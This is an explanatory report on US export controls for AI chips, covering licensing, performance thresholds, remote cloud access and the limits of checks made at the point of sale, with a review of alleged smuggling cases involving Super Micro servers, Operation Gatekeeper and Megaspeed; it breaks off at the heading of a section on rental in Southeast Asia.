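# Export Checks at the Sale of AI Chips and the Monitoring of Computing After Delivery

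## How chip exports are licensed and what happens after delivery

Export controls on AI chips are rules under which a government decides who abroad may receive the processors that train and run large AI models. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover "dual-use" goods, meaning civilian products that also have military uses. The rules matter far beyond the United States because the leading AI chip designers are US companies and the EAR also apply to many chips that foreign factories make with US technology. Most of the system consists of point-of-sale checks, in which someone examines the buyer, the destination and the declared purpose before a chip ships, but the chip then runs for years in a building the seller may never visit.

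The controls began in October 2022, when BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted advanced chips and supercomputer components bound for China. A year later, BIS revised the thresholds and expanded the list of countries. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, which BIS declined to enforce from that May. In January 2026 BIS began to consider some chip sales to China case by case. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's analysis, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a November 2026 rule rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule, added licence requirements for five more countries and imposed a control on data centers that provide large amounts of computing to companies from China and other embargoed countries.

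### One batch, from designer to data center

An order of 1,000 H100s, a data-center chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, might pass through several companies on its way to Malaysia. Nvidia designs the chip and pays a contract manufacturer in Taiwan to make it. A server builder such as Dell or Super Micro mounts the chips, typically eight to a machine, so the order becomes 125 servers. The builder sells the servers to a distributor, the distributor to a reseller, and the reseller to the company that runs the data center.

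*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) notes that some customers skip part of this route and buy directly from the chip designer or the server builder. Distributors rarely deal with end customers. There are only a few large distributors (TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics), but they sell through many small resellers scattered around the world.

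Before the servers leave, the exporter has to work out whether it needs a licence, which is BIS's permission for a particular transaction. It starts by classifying the goods. AI chips above certain performance thresholds are classified as 3A090, and computers that contain them as 4A090. This order generally needs a licence because Malaysia is one of the five countries that BIS added in November 2026, though there is an exclusion for qualifying customers with US headquarters.

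The licence application lists the parties, the quantities and the destination. The buyer declares what the chips are for in an end-use statement. The application rules, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, also require the exporter to give the combined computing capacity of each item in the shipment. Besides applying, the exporter must identify the customer and its owners and check their names against government lists of restricted parties, a duty known as know your customer (KYC).

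The exporter, or a freight forwarder acting for it, next files Electronic Export Information by entering the shipment's details in a government system before departure, and receives a transaction number as proof. By filing, it represents to the government that a licence covers the goods or that they need none, and a false statement may violate the EAR. But under BIS's regulations, a filer is not responsible for an error if it can show that it reasonably relied on what others told it, and in a chain of four or five companies, much of the information comes from others.

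The carrier adds tracking data for the containers and an air waybill or bill of lading, which describes the contents and the parties. When the shipment arrives, a warehouse writes a receiving report and enters the machines in an inventory log. The exporter's compliance staff, an outside auditor or BIS itself may later review the order by comparing these records with the licence, the purchase order and the commercial invoice, looking for a quantity, company or address that doesn't match. BIS has the authority to do such reviews, but Avellar and Grunewald write that it is unclear how systematically it does them.

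Fewer records are available after the warehouse log. BIS can use licence applications and export filings to add up what exporters have shipped to a customer over time, but that total doesn't show what is in the customer's racks today. The general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs, but Data Center Validated End Users, a special category of data-center operators with BIS authorization, must keep them and report twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald rate document checks as low in effectiveness because, they argue, a moderately resourced adversary can get past them with forged papers or an obscure corporate structure. The rating is their own judgement rather than the result of a trial, but document checks alone seem unlikely to do much better when the interested parties write most of the papers.

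### Exports, reexports and transfers

The EAR still apply after the servers reach Malaysia. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export mainly as a shipment or transmission out of the United States. If the data center company later sends 25 of its servers to Indonesia, that is a reexport, which BIS's *§ 734.14 Reexport* defines as a shipment from one foreign country to another. Even if the servers stop elsewhere on the way, the shipment counts as a reexport to Indonesia.

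Now suppose the company sells another 25 servers to a firm in the same country. This is an in-country transfer, which BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* defines as "a change in end use or end user" within a single foreign country. Because either change is enough, a server that never moves or changes hands can still undergo a transfer in the legal sense if its owner puts it to a different use. Shipping papers would not show that kind of transfer.

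Whether a reexport or transfer needs a new licence depends largely on who the recipient is and where they are. The rules are strictest for Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo. China is on that list, and BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China for this purpose. Macau is not on the list, but the chip rules regularly name it alongside the D:5 countries.

Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the buyer's headquarters and ownership as well as its location. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that an exporter needs a licence to supply any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau, even if the company itself operates elsewhere (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026, *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*). The Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese firm is therefore in much the same position as its parent.

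BIS reviews license applications with a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial, or case by case with no presumption. Advanced chips for China faced a presumption of denial until BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case review for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, the H100's successor. Among other conditions, exporters must keep shipments of a product to China and Macau at or below half of what US customers have received. The change covers only exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for reexports and in-country transfers, and for Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. As a result, BIS may consider on its merits a shipment of H200s to a data center in China, yet presume denial when the same Chinese company wants the same chips for its site in Malaysia.

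Much of the liability in this system depends on knowledge. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and an investigator can infer that awareness from a person's deliberate avoidance of the facts. According to Avellar and Grunewald, if the reseller in the Malaysian order diverts the servers, Nvidia and the server builder are not responsible unless they had knowledge that it intended to do so. But a "red flag", such as an order too large for the buyer's business or a configuration that makes no sense at the declared site, creates a duty to inquire. BIS also forbids what it calls self-blinding, such as telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing end use. The reseller is itself liable, even if it is a foreign company with no presence in the United States.

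### How the rules measure a chip

To decide which chips need a licence, BIS uses a measure of speed called total processing performance (TPP). The definition in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds a third (A × B + C), and AI models consist mostly of such steps. The formula includes a 2 because manufacturers count each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the figure on the datasheet. Bit length is the size, in bits, of the numbers being multiplied. If a chip has several processing units, their TPPs are added together.

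Nvidia's published peak for the H100, in its fastest version, is about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800. With 8-bit numbers the chip performs twice as many operations, about 1,979 trillion per second, and multiplying by 8 again gives about 15,800. TPP includes bit length so that a chip does not score twice as high merely because its operations are half as precise. If the results differ between bit lengths, the highest one counts.

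Datasheets often also list a figure twice as large for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips zeros in the data. BIS counts only dense calculations, so an H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 rather than 31,700.

The main threshold is a TPP of 4,800, and the H100's is more than three times that. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 falls into the same category if it has at least 5.92 TPP per square millimetre of silicon. Exports to China qualify for case-by-case review only if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can move data in and out of its memory, is also within a limit.

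### Capacity and cumulative compute

TPP measures a chip's capacity, meaning how fast it can calculate, so an H100 has the same TPP whether it is running at full speed or still in its box. The Malaysian order has a capacity of about 15.8 million TPP when it ships, and that figure stays the same afterwards.

What the chips have actually done over a period is their cumulative compute. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one arithmetic step on numbers with a fractional part:

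cumulative FLOP = chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of the theoretical peak that the chips actually achieve. It is well below 100 percent because they spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other. At an assumed 40 percent utilisation, the 1,000 H100s running for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) would perform 1,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 7.8 million, or roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

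For comparison, a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for training a single model. The Malaysian chips would take about eight years to perform that many operations, while ten thousand such chips would take less than ten months.

The two quantities suit different rules. Avellar and Grunewald note that a limit on the size of a training run has to be set in cumulative compute, whereas a cap on what a customer may have available at any moment is set in capacity. The quantities also differ in who can know them, and when. An exporter can read the number of chips and their peak speed off an invoice, but utilisation and running time don't exist yet on the day of the sale, and afterwards whoever operates the machines holds that information.

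### Training and inference

The same chips are used for both training and inference. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, by running very large amounts of data through it. Inference runs the finished model to produce outputs such as answers, images or code.

New capabilities come from training, so a regulator worried about them will look there first. BIS justified the controls in its 2023 rule by saying that models trained on advanced chips can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons systems and surveillance technology. But it also referred to China's "development and deployment" of such models, and deployment means inference. A model needs chips to run, and how many analysts, drones or hacking agents it can serve at once depends on the chips available.

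Training is easier to regulate than inference. A large training run has a beginning and an end and usually uses many chips that work closely together, so a threshold in FLOP fits it reasonably well. Inference can be spread over many smaller sites and can continue for as long as anyone wants the model's outputs, so there is no natural total to cap. BIS's January 2026 licensing conditions explicitly cover both. They require the facility that receives the chips to manage and limit its customers' access to them.

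### When owner, operator and user are different companies

The company that buys the servers often isn't the one that uses them. In cloud rental, or infrastructure as a service, a customer pays for time on chips that stay in someone else's building. A leasing company in Singapore might own the 125 servers, while a Malaysian operator houses them, maintains them and sells access. The user might be an AI developer in a third country who logs in over the network.

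A law about shipments is poorly suited to this kind of remote access, because no chip crosses a border when the customer logs in. In December 2023, Heim and Egan wrote in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* that the controls did not prohibit entities in China and other embargoed countries from using controlled chips through a cloud provider. They advised against a blanket ban. In their view, a provider has better means of control than a chip seller, because it can cut a customer off at any time and already measures each customer's usage for billing.

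The licensing process now takes some account of remote users. An exporter that wants case-by-case review for a sale to China must list remote users that are located in, or have an ultimate parent in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. It must also certify that the recipient will screen its own customers. The list describes users at the time of the application, but a cloud provider may take on new ones every day.

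### Where, who and what

Any check on a chip, before or after the sale, has to establish at least where the chip is, who is using it, or what it is computing. Avellar and Grunewald sort verification methods the same way, into end-location, end-user and end-use. Heim and Egan drew nearly the same distinction three years earlier, when they compared sold chips with rented ones.

Where the chips are, who uses them and what they are used for are largely independent questions. An inspector may find all 125 servers in the right racks in Malaysia while a company with a Chinese parent rents every one of them. The renter may be the company it says it is and still train a large language model on chips that it declared for weather forecasting. A harmless workload does not prove that a chip is in the country named on the licence.

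Establishing where a chip is, who uses it and what it computes also requires different kinds of evidence. Shipping papers, inspections and signals from the chip are evidence of its location, while ownership records and customer accounts are evidence of who uses it. Finding out what it computes requires examining logs or measurements from the running machines, or trusting the report of someone who has.

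## The argument that a check at the sale misses later use

The papers that an exporter collects before a shipment leaves describe a buyer, a place and a plan. Several writers on AI policy argue that such papers cannot establish what the controls exist to prevent, because any harm happens later, on the running machines. Their argument has five premises:

1. The danger from AI chips lies in what people compute with them over the chips' working life.
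2. In a point-of-sale check, the exporter and BIS examine the buyer, the destination and the declared purpose at one moment.
3. Any of these can be false at that moment or change afterwards.
4. Nothing in the check brings a later change to light.
5. A supplier can provide computing power to someone new without any chip changing hands.

If the premises are true, a point-of-sale check cannot establish whether anyone is using exported chips in a way the exporting government wanted to prevent. The check may still be worth doing, and it does not follow that somebody should monitor the chips.

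### Why the moment of sale reveals so little

BIS accepts that the danger lies in use. In its November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), it again justifies its controls by what people could do with the computing power, including cyber-espionage. Over five years at 40 percent utilisation, the 1,000 H100s of the Malaysian order would perform about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a threshold the Malaysian chips could reach in under ten months. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) discusses this and similar rules.

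A batch of chips can also come to matter more without being moved. According to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, better chips and algorithms steadily reduce the hardware needed for a model with a given dangerous capability. An order that seemed too small to worry about when BIS licensed it may be large enough for such a model three years later, even if the buyer has been honest throughout.

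According to CNAS, enforcement relies on exporters to check buyers' names against the Entity List, BIS's roster of blacklisted organisations. A new shell company can be set up within days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to expose it and add it to the list. Chips can also be reexported to a different destination after the sale. The buyer's purpose is even harder to check. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, point out that China's policy of "military-civil fusion" blurs the line between commercial and military use. A buyer there might describe its plans truthfully and still leave BIS unsure whether the army will benefit.

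False statements at the sale and later changes are different problems, though writers often treat them as one. A more careful exporter with better ownership records and more time could catch some of the false statements, but no check at the sale can catch a change that hasn't happened yet. The argument is therefore strongest in cases where everyone told the truth at the start.

Ansari argues that export controls rely on three abilities: to verify the user and the use after the sale, to detect diversion through third countries, and to stop restricted parties from getting equivalent computing power elsewhere. The controls themselves provide none of these. CNAS similarly wrote in December 2024 that exporters and Commerce officials had no reliable way to know who held exported chips or how they were using them. That is now a little out of date, since Nvidia has built software that can indicate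 which country some of its newer chips are running in. But this is a form of monitoring after delivery, and the country doesn't identify the user or the use.

CNAS also argues that because officials cannot tell harmless from harmful use after export, they apply the controls to nearly everyone who wants a sufficiently fast chip. As a result, many honest buyers need licences, and foreign manufacturers have a reason to design products that do not depend on American suppliers.

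### Computing power without a shipment

Remote access lets new people use chips that have not moved, so a government cannot rely on detecting movement to find new users. For most of the history of cloud computing, BIS treated remote access as largely outside the EAR.

The position goes back to an advisory opinion on "grid" and cloud computing, which let customers run programs on distant machines over the internet. BIS (2009) concluded that the EAR do not apply to the service itself, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The provider would still be exporting if it sent the customer controlled software, or technical instructions that were not publicly available.

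BIS also concluded that when a foreign customer runs a program on a provider's machines and exports the output, the provider does not become the exporter of that data merely by supplying the capacity, because the customer gets the main benefit. The provider did not have to ask about the customer's nationality.

There was an exception for certain weapons. A US person who knows that a service will directly assist missile work in particular countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere, needs a licence even if the service falls outside the EAR. But the person who requested the opinion had told BIS that the provider could not see which application a customer was running. Such a provider would rarely know enough for the exception to apply.

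The fourth question shows that a rule may not apply when the use it restricts cannot be observed. The EAR already restricted some remote use. License Exception APP, a standing permission for computer exports, required that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria not get access to the machines, either physically or "computationally". The requester argued that cloud software sends each job to whatever machine is free, so it is impossible to tell whether a particular person is using a restricted one. BIS agreed that the restriction was impractical and did not apply in those circumstances, but it still applied to systems on which a provider could identify individual access.

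By August 2011 BIS had issued a second opinion on cloud computing. Nixon Peabody's *The export control implications of cloud computing* (2011), a law firm's alert, noted that the two opinions put the burden of compliance on the user, not the provider. BIS's next opinion, *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), dealt with online shops whose customers use an application on the seller's server without downloading it. BIS reaffirmed its 2009 reasoning that the foreign user only sends data to a server in the United States and gets processed data back, so no software is exported, although technology may be. Some foreign government users could therefore run encryption software on the server without the licence that a download would have required.

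DeButts (2014), commenting a month later, counted this as the third opinion in the series and thought it completed the account of how cloud companies could lawfully serve customers abroad without export authorisation. None of the three was about AI chips, which BIS did not restrict until 2022. BIS wrote each opinion in answer to a particular correspondent, and warned in the 2009 letter that different facts might lead to different obligations. Still, the industry had a general principle to rely on. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, concludes that before November 2026, US controls did not bar data centres from giving remote access to users in places where shipping the same hardware would have needed a licence.

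The new rule narrows that freedom but does not wholly overturn the earlier position. BIS now also makes claims, which Morrison Foerster calls "contestable", about the legal status of older remote-access arrangements, so lawyers may keep arguing about those too. There is little left to dispute about the factual premise. BIS (2026) describes the rule in its press release as a way to stop companies from circumventing existing restrictions through remote computing in third countries.

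### Selling chips compared with renting them out

Remote access is often called a loophole, but a cloud provider keeps the chips, and with them a degree of control that a seller gives up. Heim and Egan made this comparison in 2023, when they advised BIS on how to treat cloud services:

| What a government might control | Physical chips | Cloud access |
|---|---|---|
| Which countries have access | Yes for the first destination, with no direct control over later redistribution | Yes, if the provider checks its users well enough |
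| Who uses the chips | Limited to the initial sale | Possible, through continuing identity checks |
| What they use them for | None after the sale | Possible, because the volume of use indicates the scale of a project |
| Whether use can change or stop later | None after export | High, because the provider can restrict access at any time |

They qualified the entries for physical chips by noting that a government can still punish a violation it does detect, and that mechanisms inside future chips might enforce restrictions on use.

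The comparison is a bit generous to the cloud because it sets the chip controls that existed in 2023 against what providers could do under a customer-checking scheme that Heim and Egan were themselves proposing. The term "possible" in the row on use is also broad. A provider can measure how many chip-hours a customer buys, but Heim and Egan concede that it would struggle to verify the customer's stated purpose, and some providers deliberately build services whose contents they cannot inspect.

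Controls on physical chips are so blunt because the seller loses control of the chips after delivery. Heim and Egan would not worry much about a small number of advanced chips in China, since those chips would add little to what is already available there. But someone could combine many small purchases into a large cluster, so BIS has reason to restrict small purchases too. A cloud provider could serve a small customer and refuse service only when the customer's use grew.

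In practice, providers had little legal reason to do so. Tang and Tran describe cloud platforms as an increasingly easy route to computing power for restricted companies because no dedicated controls covered the platforms. They also expect demand to shift between renting computing power and buying chips. If governments tighten cloud access while some chips remain obtainable, companies may buy chips instead, some of them from smugglers. If chips become easier to buy, demand for rented computing may fall.

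### The EAR already cover later transfers

A lawyer reading the five premises would object that they describe only part of the system. The EAR also cover reexports and in-country transfers, including a change of end use. On this view, the rules first apply at the sale and continue to apply for the life of the chip.

The objection is correct that export controls do not legally end at the border, and any version of the argument that assumes they do is wrong. But the objection does not explain how anyone would learn of a breach. If a company moves 25 servers to another country without telling the exporter, the move is illegal, but the exporter's file does not change. The supplier's liability depends on knowledge, and the supplier usually has no reason to know of a change that occurs years later.

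Penalties may deter some buyers anyway. Suppose a reseller stands to gain $5 million by diverting a batch and would pay $20 million if investigators found out. A reseller that cares only about money would be deterred if the chance of detection were above 25 percent. Raising the fine to $100 million lowers that threshold to 5 percent, but a company with few assets, or one that can dissolve itself, may never pay. Deterrence also requires a credible way to detect diversion, and the paperwork from the sale offers little help with that.

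The rules on known end uses have the same weakness. Under the 2009 opinion, a cloud provider had to act if it knew of certain weapons programmes, but it did not have to ask about nationality, which might have led it to look more closely. The duty to act on knowledge is much stronger when providers also have a duty to find out. The November 2026 rule moves toward such a duty by requiring data centers to examine who owns and controls their customers.

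### Limiting the number of chips

A better objection is that a government may not need to know how people use the chips, provided it limits how many they have. Utilisation cannot exceed 100 percent, so the number of chips sets a ceiling on the computing they can do:

cumulative FLOP ≤ chips × peak FLOP per second × seconds

A ceiling doesn't require anyone to read a customer's logs or ask what its models are for, so it avoids the harm that CNAS fears intrusive surveillance could do to American companies and democratic values. It also applies to uses that no regulator anticipated, and it restrains inference as well as training.

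The January 2026 cap on shipments to China and Macau, at half the US volume, is a limit of this kind. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that it would allow Chinese buyers just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make that year. The H200 has about the same peak speed as the H100. A million of them at 40 percent utilisation would perform roughly 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year, enough for more than 120 training runs at the 10²⁶ threshold in the revoked US executive order. Beijing may not let its companies buy that many, but even a tenth of them could support a dozen such runs a year, so this cap is too high to determine what the chips will be used for.

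A government could set a lower quota, but a national quota counts only the chips shipped to that nation. A Chinese company that cannot get more H200s at home might rent chips in Malaysia, which would not count against China's quota. BIS evidently did not think limiting quantity was enough by itself, because the licence conditions printed in the Federal Register also require the recipient to screen customers and prevent unauthorised remote access.

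Limits on individual buyers have a similar problem. Ten companies may each buy a harmless number of chips and then sell them to an eleventh. To enforce a limit on what any one company holds, a government has to track ownership after the sale, which is still monitoring, though easier than inspecting computation. And if algorithms keep improving as CNAS expects, a fixed number of chips will support more capable models each year, and the government will have to keep lowering the limit to achieve the same effect.

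CNAS discusses a technical version that would build the limit into the chips. A mechanism would restrict how many chips can exchange data at high speed, which would cap the size of the cluster that can train a model. Enforcing the cap would not require anyone to see the model. The cap would do less to limit inference, which does not need one large cluster. CNAS also cautions that existing hardware protections would need considerable strengthening to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

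How far a quantity limit can replace monitoring therefore depends on what the controls are for. A strict limit on chips, with some accounting for rentals, could achieve most of the aim of holding down a country's total computing power. But if the aim is to let ordinary companies buy chips while keeping them from a military laboratory, a limit on the total is not enough, because the total doesn't show who uses the chips. Tang and Tran think the United States has never settled whether its policy is meant to cap China's capability, slow its growth or shape the conditions under which it develops.

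### Is there a forbidden computation?

Even if a government received a report of everything a chip computed, it might not know what to object to. Training a model for drug discovery and training one for weapons design both consist mostly of multiplying large arrays of numbers, and the same general chatbot may help both a student and a hacker. If nobody can define which computations are forbidden, the argument for looking beyond the sale seems to fail.

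It would be a mistake to answer this by pretending that chips can be sorted into good and bad ones by their arithmetic.

 

Regulators can avoid much of the problem by defining what they restrict by scale or customer, since neither definition requires them to judge the content of a calculation. A training run above 10²⁵ FLOP is a reasonably clear category, whatever the model is for. So is supplying more than a certain amount of computing power to companies headquartered in an embargoed country, which is how BIS framed its November 2026 rule.

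The amount of computing used for a model is an imperfect measure of how dangerous it is. Ansari notes that the computing used for leading models has doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold soon covers models that are no longer exceptional. The EU and US thresholds have also relied on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them.

BIS has nonetheless exempted one use, "commercial recommender systems", from its new licence requirement for data centers because it considers them a lesser threat to national security. These include the systems that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. The exemption suggests that a regulator can describe at least some permitted uses in ordinary language. It also makes the evidence problem harder, since an operator that relies on it must either learn something about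 its customer's workload or take the customer's word for it.

The objection therefore succeeds against a plan to search all computation for forbidden content. It is much weaker against rules about who receives computing power and how much, which are the kind governments have mostly written.

### A data center that changes only its tenant

Suppose the Malaysian company receives its 1,000 H100s under a valid licence and rents them all to a Japanese weather-forecasting firm, as it said it would. Two years later the firm leaves. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese AI developer takes over the whole contract.

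An inspector who visits the building will see no change. Every statement in the licence application was true when the exporter made it. A limit on the number of chips sold to the company would make no difference either, because the company has not bought any more.

Before November 2026, the operator could have cited the 2009 opinion to argue that it was supplying a service outside the EAR and had no duty to ask about nationality. A critic might have replied that the chips themselves were still subject to the EAR and had acquired a new end user. The new rule settles the question for cases this large. The owner, operator or other party making the transfer needs a licence if a data center begins to supply significant computing power to such a customer after the original export. The Malaysian chips total 15.8 million TPP, above the threshold of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. According to Morrison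 Foerster, the duty applies even if the current holder of the chips took no part in the original sale.

But the legal change doesn't make the new tenant visible to BIS. The operator has the contract and billing records and can find out who owns the subsidiary, but the original exporter may never hear of the change. BIS will learn of it if the operator applies for a licence, if somebody reports it, or if an investigator obtains the operator's records.

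The argument is still sound after this example, but it is narrower than the five premises first suggest. The law can bind an owner long after the sale, and a strict limit on chips can restrict the total computing power available without anyone monitoring its use. But a government could not learn from either measure who is using a particular set of chips today, or from any improved version of the original check. That information has to come from the data center while it is operating. Here, a truthful customer list with the ultimate owners' names would have been enough, so the information need not include the computation itself. But if the Japanese firm had stayed and quietly changed its workload, the list would not have revealed the change.

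## Resale, rental and change of purpose in practice

After a sale is approved, the chips' user or purpose can differ from what was approved in three ways. In resale, the buyer passes the chips to somebody else, either as planned from the start or because an opportunity came up later. In rental, the buyer keeps the chips but sells their computing time to a customer who was not checked at the sale. In a change of purpose, the buyer uses the chips itself, but for something other than what it declared.

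The evidence is uneven. Resale to China has led to indictments and guilty pleas because it involves a physical shipment and usually false papers. Renting chips abroad to Chinese companies was largely legal until November 2026, so it has led to few court cases, and the most detailed figures come from one company's internal records. A change of purpose may leave no written record.

### The Super Micro indictment

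In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men over servers made by Super Micro: Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member, Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Willy Sun, an outside broker. According to the Justice Department's announcement, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, they had a company in Southeast Asia order about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that large numbers of these went on to China without a licence, including at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025.

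Super Micro carried out the check at the sale itself. Its staff had to approve each allocation of servers, and the defendants allegedly gave them false documents naming the Southeast Asian company as the end user. Much of what a screener could look up was true, because that company existed, placed the orders and received the servers, and the alleged lie was about what would happen to them afterwards.

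Super Micro also checked after delivery. Its auditors visited a warehouse in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that the auditors saw some of the thousands of non-working replicas that the defendants had staged in place of servers already in China. Sun and another broker allegedly prepared some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection. Avellar and Grunewald write that one defendant impersonated an assistant from the facility's local law firm during that inspection.

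If the allegations are true, a visit spent counting machines and reading labels provided little more assurance than another document would have. A test that only a working server could pass, such as starting up machines an inspector chose at random, would have exposed the substitution.

Sun has since pleaded guilty. *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Freifeld, 2026) dates the plea to 8 October, and AsiaOne's article of the same title (2026) lists four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods. Liaw denies the charges, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the indictment. Supermicro is not a defendant, as it pointed out in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026).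 Prosecutors say its compliance team was among those deceived.

### Operation Gatekeeper and the domestic buyer

In the cases that US authorities call Operation Gatekeeper, some of the deception took place before the chips left the United States. The Justice Department's December 2025 *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes the guilty pleas of Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, using shipping papers that misdescribed the goods and the recipients. More than $50 million in funding came by wire from China.

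Prosecutors also charged two other men, who are presumed innocent. One of them allegedly worked with people who bought chips through intermediaries, falsely saying that the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries to which they could be exported without a licence. The export papers allegedly described the chips as generic computer parts.

A seller that believes its customer is American has no export to license, so the only point-of-sale check it can still make is to ask who the customer is. When the chips leave the country, the exporter writes the filing, and BIS has little reason to inspect a shipment described as generic parts. Opening the crates would have revealed that the contents didn't match the filing. Asking the supposed American customer to show the chips in use a few months later would have revealed that it didn't have them.

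The Justice Department has brought other similar cases. In *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, prosecutors allege that three people sought millions of dollars' worth of chips from a Californian hardware company for shipment to China through Thailand. *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* concerns four people living in the United States who were charged with conspiring to export Nvidia chips to China.

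In the Super Micro and Gatekeeper cases, the alleged plan from the outset was to send the chips to China. These cases therefore concern false statements at the sale, some of which a more suspicious seller might have caught, rather than an honest buyer who later runs short of money and sells its racks to the highest bidder. Honest buyers may still do this, but prosecutors need to prove knowledge, and forged papers are good evidence of it, so the cases that reach court are probably skewed toward planned deception.

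### Megaspeed and Nvidia's own checks

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that US and Singaporean authorities are investigating over possible smuggling of Nvidia chips to China. It denies wrongdoing. Nobody has proved diversion, but the case is useful because Nvidia executives have testified about what their company checked and when.

Nvidia reviewed Megaspeed about three years ago, when Megaspeed applied to become a customer. A congressional aide told Tim Teter, Nvidia's top lawyer, that Megaspeed had passed to an apparent shell company days earlier and had no reported revenue. Teter replied that the review "did not find any red flags", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no ‘red flags’ during customer review* (2026). Unclear ownership and a lack of revenue together look like the kind of thing BIS tells exporters to ask about in its guidance, though a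 lack of revenue alone proves little, since a new company may well have none.

The first sign of trouble that Nvidia acted on came from the data centers. Chief executive Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia had tried to examine its chips at Megaspeed, but Megaspeed had blocked some of the checks. "They didn't want us to look at all the boxes," he said, as quoted in AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Huang also said that computers often sit in boxes for weeks or months before anyone sets them up. Refusing to let anyone open the boxes is therefore somewhat stronger evidence of smuggling than the unopened boxes themselves, which are weak evidence. A full count of working chips at the Malaysian sites could have shown whether any were missing.

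Teter then put Megaspeed on an internal list of companies that Nvidia would not sell to. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) dates this to June 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), a press release from its Republican majority, gives October 2025. Either way, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed more than a year before the US government blacklisted the company on 23 November 2026. Teter testified that Nvidia had not told the government of its decision.

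According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Teter indicated that Nvidia may also not have told the companies that build servers around its chips about the block on Megaspeed. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, recorded an $804 million order for Nvidia systems from a Californian server maker, Aivres, in July 2025. If NPR's date is right, that was a month after Nvidia had decided to stop selling to Megaspeed. It is unknown whether the order went ahead.

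Huang's testimony also changed Nvidia's public position. The company had long denied that its most advanced chips were reaching China, but Huang told senators that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". He maintained that Nvidia had followed the rules and had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled anything. He blamed the supply chain, where the culprit might be a customer of a customer's customer. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that he also said Nvidia was working to strengthen its safeguards.

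It is unclear how much weight Nvidia's account deserves. Huang had an undisclosed relationship with Megaspeed's former head. Teter, asked whether Huang had wanted help with the government over Megaspeed as a favour to that executive, said that one "must consider the possibility". Nvidia also had a commercial interest in the outcome of its own customer review.

Teter compared chips to Toyota pickup trucks, whose maker does not know where they all are. The comparison is fair for the law as it stood and for most hardware already sold. But a company that buys billions of dollars' worth of servers is much easier to visit than a truck owner, and Nvidia did ask to visit.

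### Rental in Southeast Asia

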